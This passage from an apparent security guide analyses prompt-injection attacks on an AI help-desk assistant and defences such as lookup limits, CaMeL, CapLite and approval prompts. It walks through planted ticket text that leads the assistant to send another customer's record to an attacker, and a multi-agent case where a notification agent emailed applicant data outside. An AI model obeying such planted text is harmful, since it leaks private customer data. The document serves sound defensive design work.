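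A search by wording may therefore miss some victims. It is more reliable to search the logs for every task in which the assistant looked up one customer and replied to another. Some of those tasks will involve honest customers who used a second address, so a person will have to review them. If the logs lack the context sources and the contents of the replies, the company may be unable to tell which customers' records the assistant sent out, and might have to notify everyone whose record it looked up.

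Deciding when to turn the lookup tool back on is also harder than after a normal repair, because a company that only rewrites the assistant's instructions can't confirm with a single test that the new wording works. If ordinary code instead limits each lookup to the ticket's author, testers can check the rule directly and the tool can return to service much sooner.

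## Limiting what a misled model can do

If ordinary code limits each lookup to the ticket's author, the limit holds even when the model follows the planted paragraph in ticket 4190. An assessor should assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and look for other deterministic safeguards like this one, which are rules enforced by ordinary code. David C estimates the impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

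At the help desk, someone with direct access could look up any customer and email the result to anyone. The controls have to limit what that person could do.

### Which familiar controls still hold

| Control | Does it hold if the model obeys planted text? | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Yes | Nothing |
| Outbound network limits | Yes, for blocked destinations | Nothing |
| Argument validation | Yes, for malformed or forbidden values | Nothing |
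| Permissions | Partly | Reduce them once the model reads an outsider's text |
| Rate limits | Partly | Count customers per task as well as requests |
| Keyword filters | Rarely | Use them for alerts, not as a barrier |
| Trust in an authenticated caller | No | Check what each call would do |

A sandbox works the same way for an AI tool server as for a traditional server because the operating system enforces it. The NSA recommends standard mechanisms such as AppArmor on Linux and AppContainers on Windows, and advises denying a tool server access to any files or internal networks it doesn't need. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider an assistant that writes and runs Python to analyse a database. They judge that a sandbox would stop harmful code from reaching production systems without limiting the assistant's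 usefulness. The assistant could still leak private data through the analysis it returns.

For outbound traffic, the NSA suggests a filtering proxy that allows only specific addresses and methods. This stops a misled model from sending data to an unknown website, but not from misusing a permitted channel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an injected prompt that makes a model in a sandbox with email access send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The attacker in ticket 4190 uses `send_reply`, which the help desk can't block because it needs the tool to reply to tickets.

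Argument validation still stops a path outside the permitted folder, but not Dana's address, which is valid.

A limit on requests per minute would not affect ticket 4190, which takes three calls, the same as a legitimate ticket. A limit of one customer's record per ticket would instead cap the loss from each successful injection. The company can also limit how many tickets each sender may submit, although an attacker can use several addresses.

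Official advice on keyword filters conflicts. The NSA recommends scanning outputs for disallowed keywords, but David C warns against this. A filter is cheap and may catch crude attempts, so keeping one for alerts is reasonable. But the paragraph in ticket 4190 reads like a support procedure and contains nothing that a filter would obviously list. A company that gave the assistant wider permissions because it had a filter would be worse off than one that had no filter and kept permissions narrow.

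### Lowering the model's privileges to match the author

Permissions normally depend on who makes a request. For a model, they should also depend on whose text it has read. David C passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If several people wrote parts of the context, the model keeps only the rights they all share:

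$$\text{Allowed} = \bigcap_{a \,\in\, \text{authors}} \text{Rights}(a)$$

The assistant has the employee's rights until it opens a ticket. After it reads Dana's ticket, it can do only what the company would let Dana do herself, such as view her orders and receive a reply. After it reads the attacker's ticket, 4190, it can look up only the attacker's own record, so the planted request for Dana's record fails.

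The rule also affects which fields a lookup returns. A customer record may contain staff notes or a fraud warning that the customer can't see on the website. Planted text could make the model quote these in a reply to the customer, so `query_customers` should leave them out.

To apply the rule, the host has to know who wrote the text, but a public form may accept any email address. If an attacker enters Dana's address, the assistant will look up Dana's record, but the reply will go to Dana. A tool that changed a delivery address would be more dangerous, because the attacker would benefit without seeing the reply. The assistant should have no such tool unless the customer has logged in.

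The lower privileges have to last as long as the text remains in the context. If an employee deals with Dana's ticket and then asks about another customer in the same conversation, the second lookup would be blocked. The host can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each ticket.

### Sixty routes through twelve tools

Suppose another company assistant has four tools that read untrusted text, five that read private data and three that send data out. To steal data, an attacker needs one of each, so there are

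$$4 \times 5 \times 3 = 60$$

possible three-tool routes. Each tool may look harmless in its own review. Adding one more private-data tool creates 12 new routes, while removing one outbound tool still leaves 40.

The host can close all 60 by blocking the three outbound tools once the model has read any untrusted text. This works whether the model reads the private data before or after the planted instruction, because the sending always comes last. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger a consequential action.

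This rule works only if the company has correctly identified its outbound tools. Any tool that writes where outsiders can read is outbound. In the Supabase demonstration, the data left through a new message in a ticket, and in the GitHub one, through a pull request. A tool that fetches web pages belongs in both groups, since the address it requests can contain private data. Some chat windows also load images from addresses in the model's answer, which can leak data without any tool call. The rule prevents damage inside the company, such as deleted records, only if the host also blocks destructive tools.

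The rule also fails if the assistant passes its output to another agent. The second agent may never have read a ticket or web page, so its host leaves its outbound tools on. A planted instruction in the first agent's summary can then trigger those tools. To prevent this, the first host has to attach a warning label to the output, and the second host has to act on it. The NSA similarly advises treating the output of every tool and model as untrusted input to the next step.

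The blanket rule would be too restrictive for the help desk. Every task begins with an untrusted ticket and ends with a reply, so the rule would prevent the assistant from ever replying.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published a more selective design, CaMeL, in 2025. It lets an agent send data after reading untrusted text, as long as the text didn't choose the action and the recipient may see the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

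1. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no tool results. It writes a Python program that sets out every step.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the results in variables, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs to interpret a piece of text, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
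4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and tracks which later values depend on it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, a policy may forbid sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

For ticket 4190, the program might look like this:

```python
ticket = read_ticket("4190")
record = query_customers(ticket.sender)
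reply = quarantined_model("Answer this ticket", ticket, record)
send_reply(ticket.sender, reply)
```

Only the quarantined model reads the planted paragraph. It can't add a lookup of Dana, because the program is already written and its only lookup is of the sender.

The policy check is necessary because the planning model might instead have written a program that uses the quarantined model to identify which customer the ticket is about, then looks that customer up. The planted text could then supply Dana's address without changing the program. The interpreter would label the reply as containing Dana's data, and a suitable policy, which someone at the company has to write, would stop `send_reply` because the recipient isn't Dana.

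### CaMeL's results and cost

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL and several other defences, including their own CapLite, with 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel. Apart from CaMeL, each defence from earlier work has the agent's own model write restrictions, such as a list of allowed calls, which code then enforces.

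| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, and 17 of the 20 that succeeded were against one small model. But it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent and used more than three times as many tokens. Many tasks failed because the small models couldn't write a working program. Granite-4.2-8B failed to produce a program that could run in 68% of attempts.

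The table shows tasks completed without an attack because AgentDojo's attacks can distort the measure of tasks completed under attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the planted text sometimes replaces information the agent needs, so even a perfectly secure agent would fail the task.

Stronger models lose less function under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave every agent in a multi-agent system its own CaMeL and tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Even the smaller drop is a large loss for a company that wants its assistant to finish routine work.

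The number of extra tokens the design uses depends on how predictable the task is. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a graphical interface, output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000 because the planning model had to write long programs that allowed for many possible screens. The help desk has a milder form of this problem. The planning model can't tell from "Please deal with ticket 4190" what the customer wants, so it would have to write a branch for late parcels, another for double charges, and so on.

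### What can still go wrong with a fixed plan

A fixed plan doesn't control what goes into a message. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. Planted text in the calendar can't change the recipient or add an action, but it can replace the email's contents with any text. Planted text may also influence which of the program's existing branches runs.

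CaMeL's labels have a gap too, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). For example, a program might change a value only if a customer has an unpaid bill. If the customer has none, the unchanged value reveals this, but CaMeL doesn't label the value because that branch never ran. Most systems of this kind tolerate a leak of one yes-or-no answer per run. The leak would matter more in a program that tested many customers.

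The most serious gap appears when CaMeL agents communicate with each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three such agents and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and an orchestrating agent had the information summarised. Both followed their original plans. But the orchestrator then included the summary in its request to a notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. That model wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

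The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, divides each request that one agent sends another into instructions and data. The planning model sees the instructions, which must not depend on any tool output, while the data travels separately with its labels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lost another 3.2 percentage points of task success on average.

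The attacks were too easy for GPT-5.5, which resisted all of them even without a defence. The 0.0% attack success rate with multi-CaMeL is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The better reason to trust multi-CaMeL is that its rule doesn't depend on how an attacker words the planted text. The tests didn't use any data-flow policies, so they didn't measure how well a company could write them.

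### Who should write the restrictions?

In the middle rows of the AgentDojo table, the agent's own model writes the restrictions. Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. They also blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that agents tried to make under attack, so they were often both too loose and too strict. Bigger models didn't help, and in the Qwen3 family the attack success rate against Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, probably because larger models followed planted instructions more often. The largest model in the study has only 35 billion parameters, so frontier models might write better policies.

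CapLite uses fixed rules instead. The model commits to a list of changes, such as payments or messages, before it reads any tool result. Code then checks that the user's request contains every value that determines whom or what a change affects. Both parts matter, as tests on eight of the models showed. Of 7,432 attacks, 53 succeeded when the model could add changes after reading tool results, and 106 succeeded without the code check.

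But CapLite's perfect score wouldn't protect the help desk. The design restricts changes but not most reading, so planted text could still lead the model to look up Dana. It also doesn't restrict the text of a message. Because "Please deal with ticket 4190" doesn't state a recipient, CapLite would ask the employee to confirm the address. The employee would see that it belonged to the ticket's author, approve it, and send Dana's record to the attacker. A company considering such a product should check which harms its guarantee covers.

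### Three design patterns compared

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that limit what planted text can do, and CaMeL is an example of one of them. Three simpler ones would affect the help desk like this:

| Pattern | How the help desk would work | Effect on ticket 4190 | Function lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of a fixed set of responses, and code fills in the details | At worst, the attacker gets the wrong standard response | Answers to unusual questions |
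| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading the ticket | Attack may still succeed | Extra steps that the ticket turns out to need |
| Two models with a strict format | A model without tools reduces the ticket to a category and an order number, and a second model acts on those | Dana's address doesn't fit the format | Details that the format leaves out |

Planning first would not stop the attack in ticket 4190. The plan for a legitimate ticket is to read it, look up a customer and send a reply. The attack needs the same calls in the same order, with a different address in the customer lookup. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that planted text can still influence the arguments passed to planned calls. In their example, a hidden instruction in a message makes an email assistant search for more sensitive information and include it in the reply.

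The two-model pattern offers a better balance, but code still has to check that the order number belongs to the ticket's author. Otherwise, an attacker who knew one of Dana's order numbers could use it instead of her address.

A system can use one of these patterns for only some of its tasks. The help desk could use fixed responses for parcel tracking, which probably accounts for many tickets, and pass anything unusual to an employee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to protect against every threat.

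### What a person can catch by approving calls

Many companies will want an employee to approve risky calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues agree that this can stop many attacks, but warn about approval fatigue. Their argument draws on research into mental fatigue and app notifications, not on tests of people approving tool calls, so it doesn't show how quickly approvers' attention declines.

If the help desk receives 1,000 tickets a day and each needs three calls, approving every call means 3,000 decisions. At five seconds each, that takes more than four hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless calls. If code instead asks for approval only when the assistant tries to look up someone other than the ticket's author, and this happens with 2% of honest tickets, an employee would see about 20 prompts a day, each with a specific question.

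Even an attentive approver can miss some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention stolen data hidden in an email as non-printing characters. They also describe a coding agent that adds a reference to a malicious package in the code instead of installing the package itself. The developer sees an ordinary edit and installs the package later, when the program fails to run. On a phone or smart speaker, even a normal email is hard to review.

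An approval can also go out of date, as it did when the trivia server in the WhatsApp demonstration changed its description.

For ticket 4190, a useful confirmation prompt would read: "The ticket is from one customer, but the reply contains Dana's record. Send it?" Ordinary code should write this prompt from the labels and arguments, because if the model wrote it, planted text could influence the description as well as the action. The code should also remove non-printing characters and show the full message and recipient.

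Approval works best for rare actions that a person can judge from the screen, such as a large refund. It is a poor substitute for a lookup limit, which can stop the wrong record from reaching the model.

### Where the available MCP defences sit

A company might hope to buy these controls. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, listed 49 kinds of attack on MCP systems and assigned each to the layer that should stop it first. They then judged which attacks each of 13 products and research prototypes could address.

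| Layer | Highest coverage by any one defence | Defences that cover nothing in this layer, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | 4 |
| Tool server | 50% | 3 |
| Network transport | 50% | 10 |
| Model | 44% | 5 |
| Host application | 38% | 3 |
| Client | 36% | 5 |

Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that developers put defences where tools are easiest to inspect, rather than where a component has enough information and authority to stop an attack. For example, only the host has both the ticket and the customer lookup, yet no defence covers more than 38% of the attacks assigned to the host. Eight of the 13 defences could address prompt injection in general, but none covers control-flow hijacking, in which planted content redirects an agent's sequence of tool calls.

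The broad pattern in these percentages is more useful than any one product's score. The percentages measure whether a defence could plausibly apply to an attack, not how often it works, and they count every attack equally. The transport figures are also inconsistent, since the text says only one product covers any attacks there, while the table gives two others 25%.

The study also names a fallback layer for each attack, which is good practice in any assessment. At the help desk, the host should limit lookups to the ticket's author, and the database should enforce the same limit in case the host has a bug. A scanner that checks tool descriptions would help with the calendar server but not with a hostile ticket.

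### Choosing controls for the help desk

The help desk can keep most of its usefulness with a few rules in ordinary code:

| Rule | What it prevents | Function lost |
|---|---|---|
| Look up only the ticket's author, and return only fields that the customer could see | The theft of Dana's record in ticket 4190 | Automatic answers to people who write from a second address, or that depend on staff notes |
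| Reply only to the ticket's author | A copy to an outside accountant or archive | Legitimate requests to copy in someone else |
| Start a new conversation for each ticket | Planted text that affects later tickets | Comparisons between tickets, such as spotting a common fault |
| Keep other tool servers off this assistant | Instructions in the calendar server's description | Booking a call with the customer |
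| Run the database server in a sandbox that can reach only the database | Theft by the package's publisher over the network | Almost none |
| Have an employee approve refunds and account changes | Fraud through a planted request | Immediate refunds, and changes outside working hours |

The first rule gives the most protection against ticket 4190, and the second is a useful backup if the lookup limit fails. Neither requires CaMeL, because the help desk's tasks are so similar that a developer can write the rules once. CaMeL's lower success rate would also be hard to justify for answering questions about parcels. It makes more sense for an assistant with many tools and varied requests, where nobody could write a suitable plan in advance.

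The rule on second addresses will probably cause the most complaints. The company could let customers register several addresses, or send them a login link before the assistant looks anything up. Either change would restore much of the lost function without letting the model choose which customer to look up.

An attacker could still influence the reply to their own ticket. Planted text might make the assistant promise a refund that the company doesn't owe, or say something embarrassing that the attacker then publishes. Code can hold back replies that mention a refund amount, but it can't recognise every misleading sentence. If the company can't accept that risk, it should use fixed responses or have an employee read each reply before it goes out.
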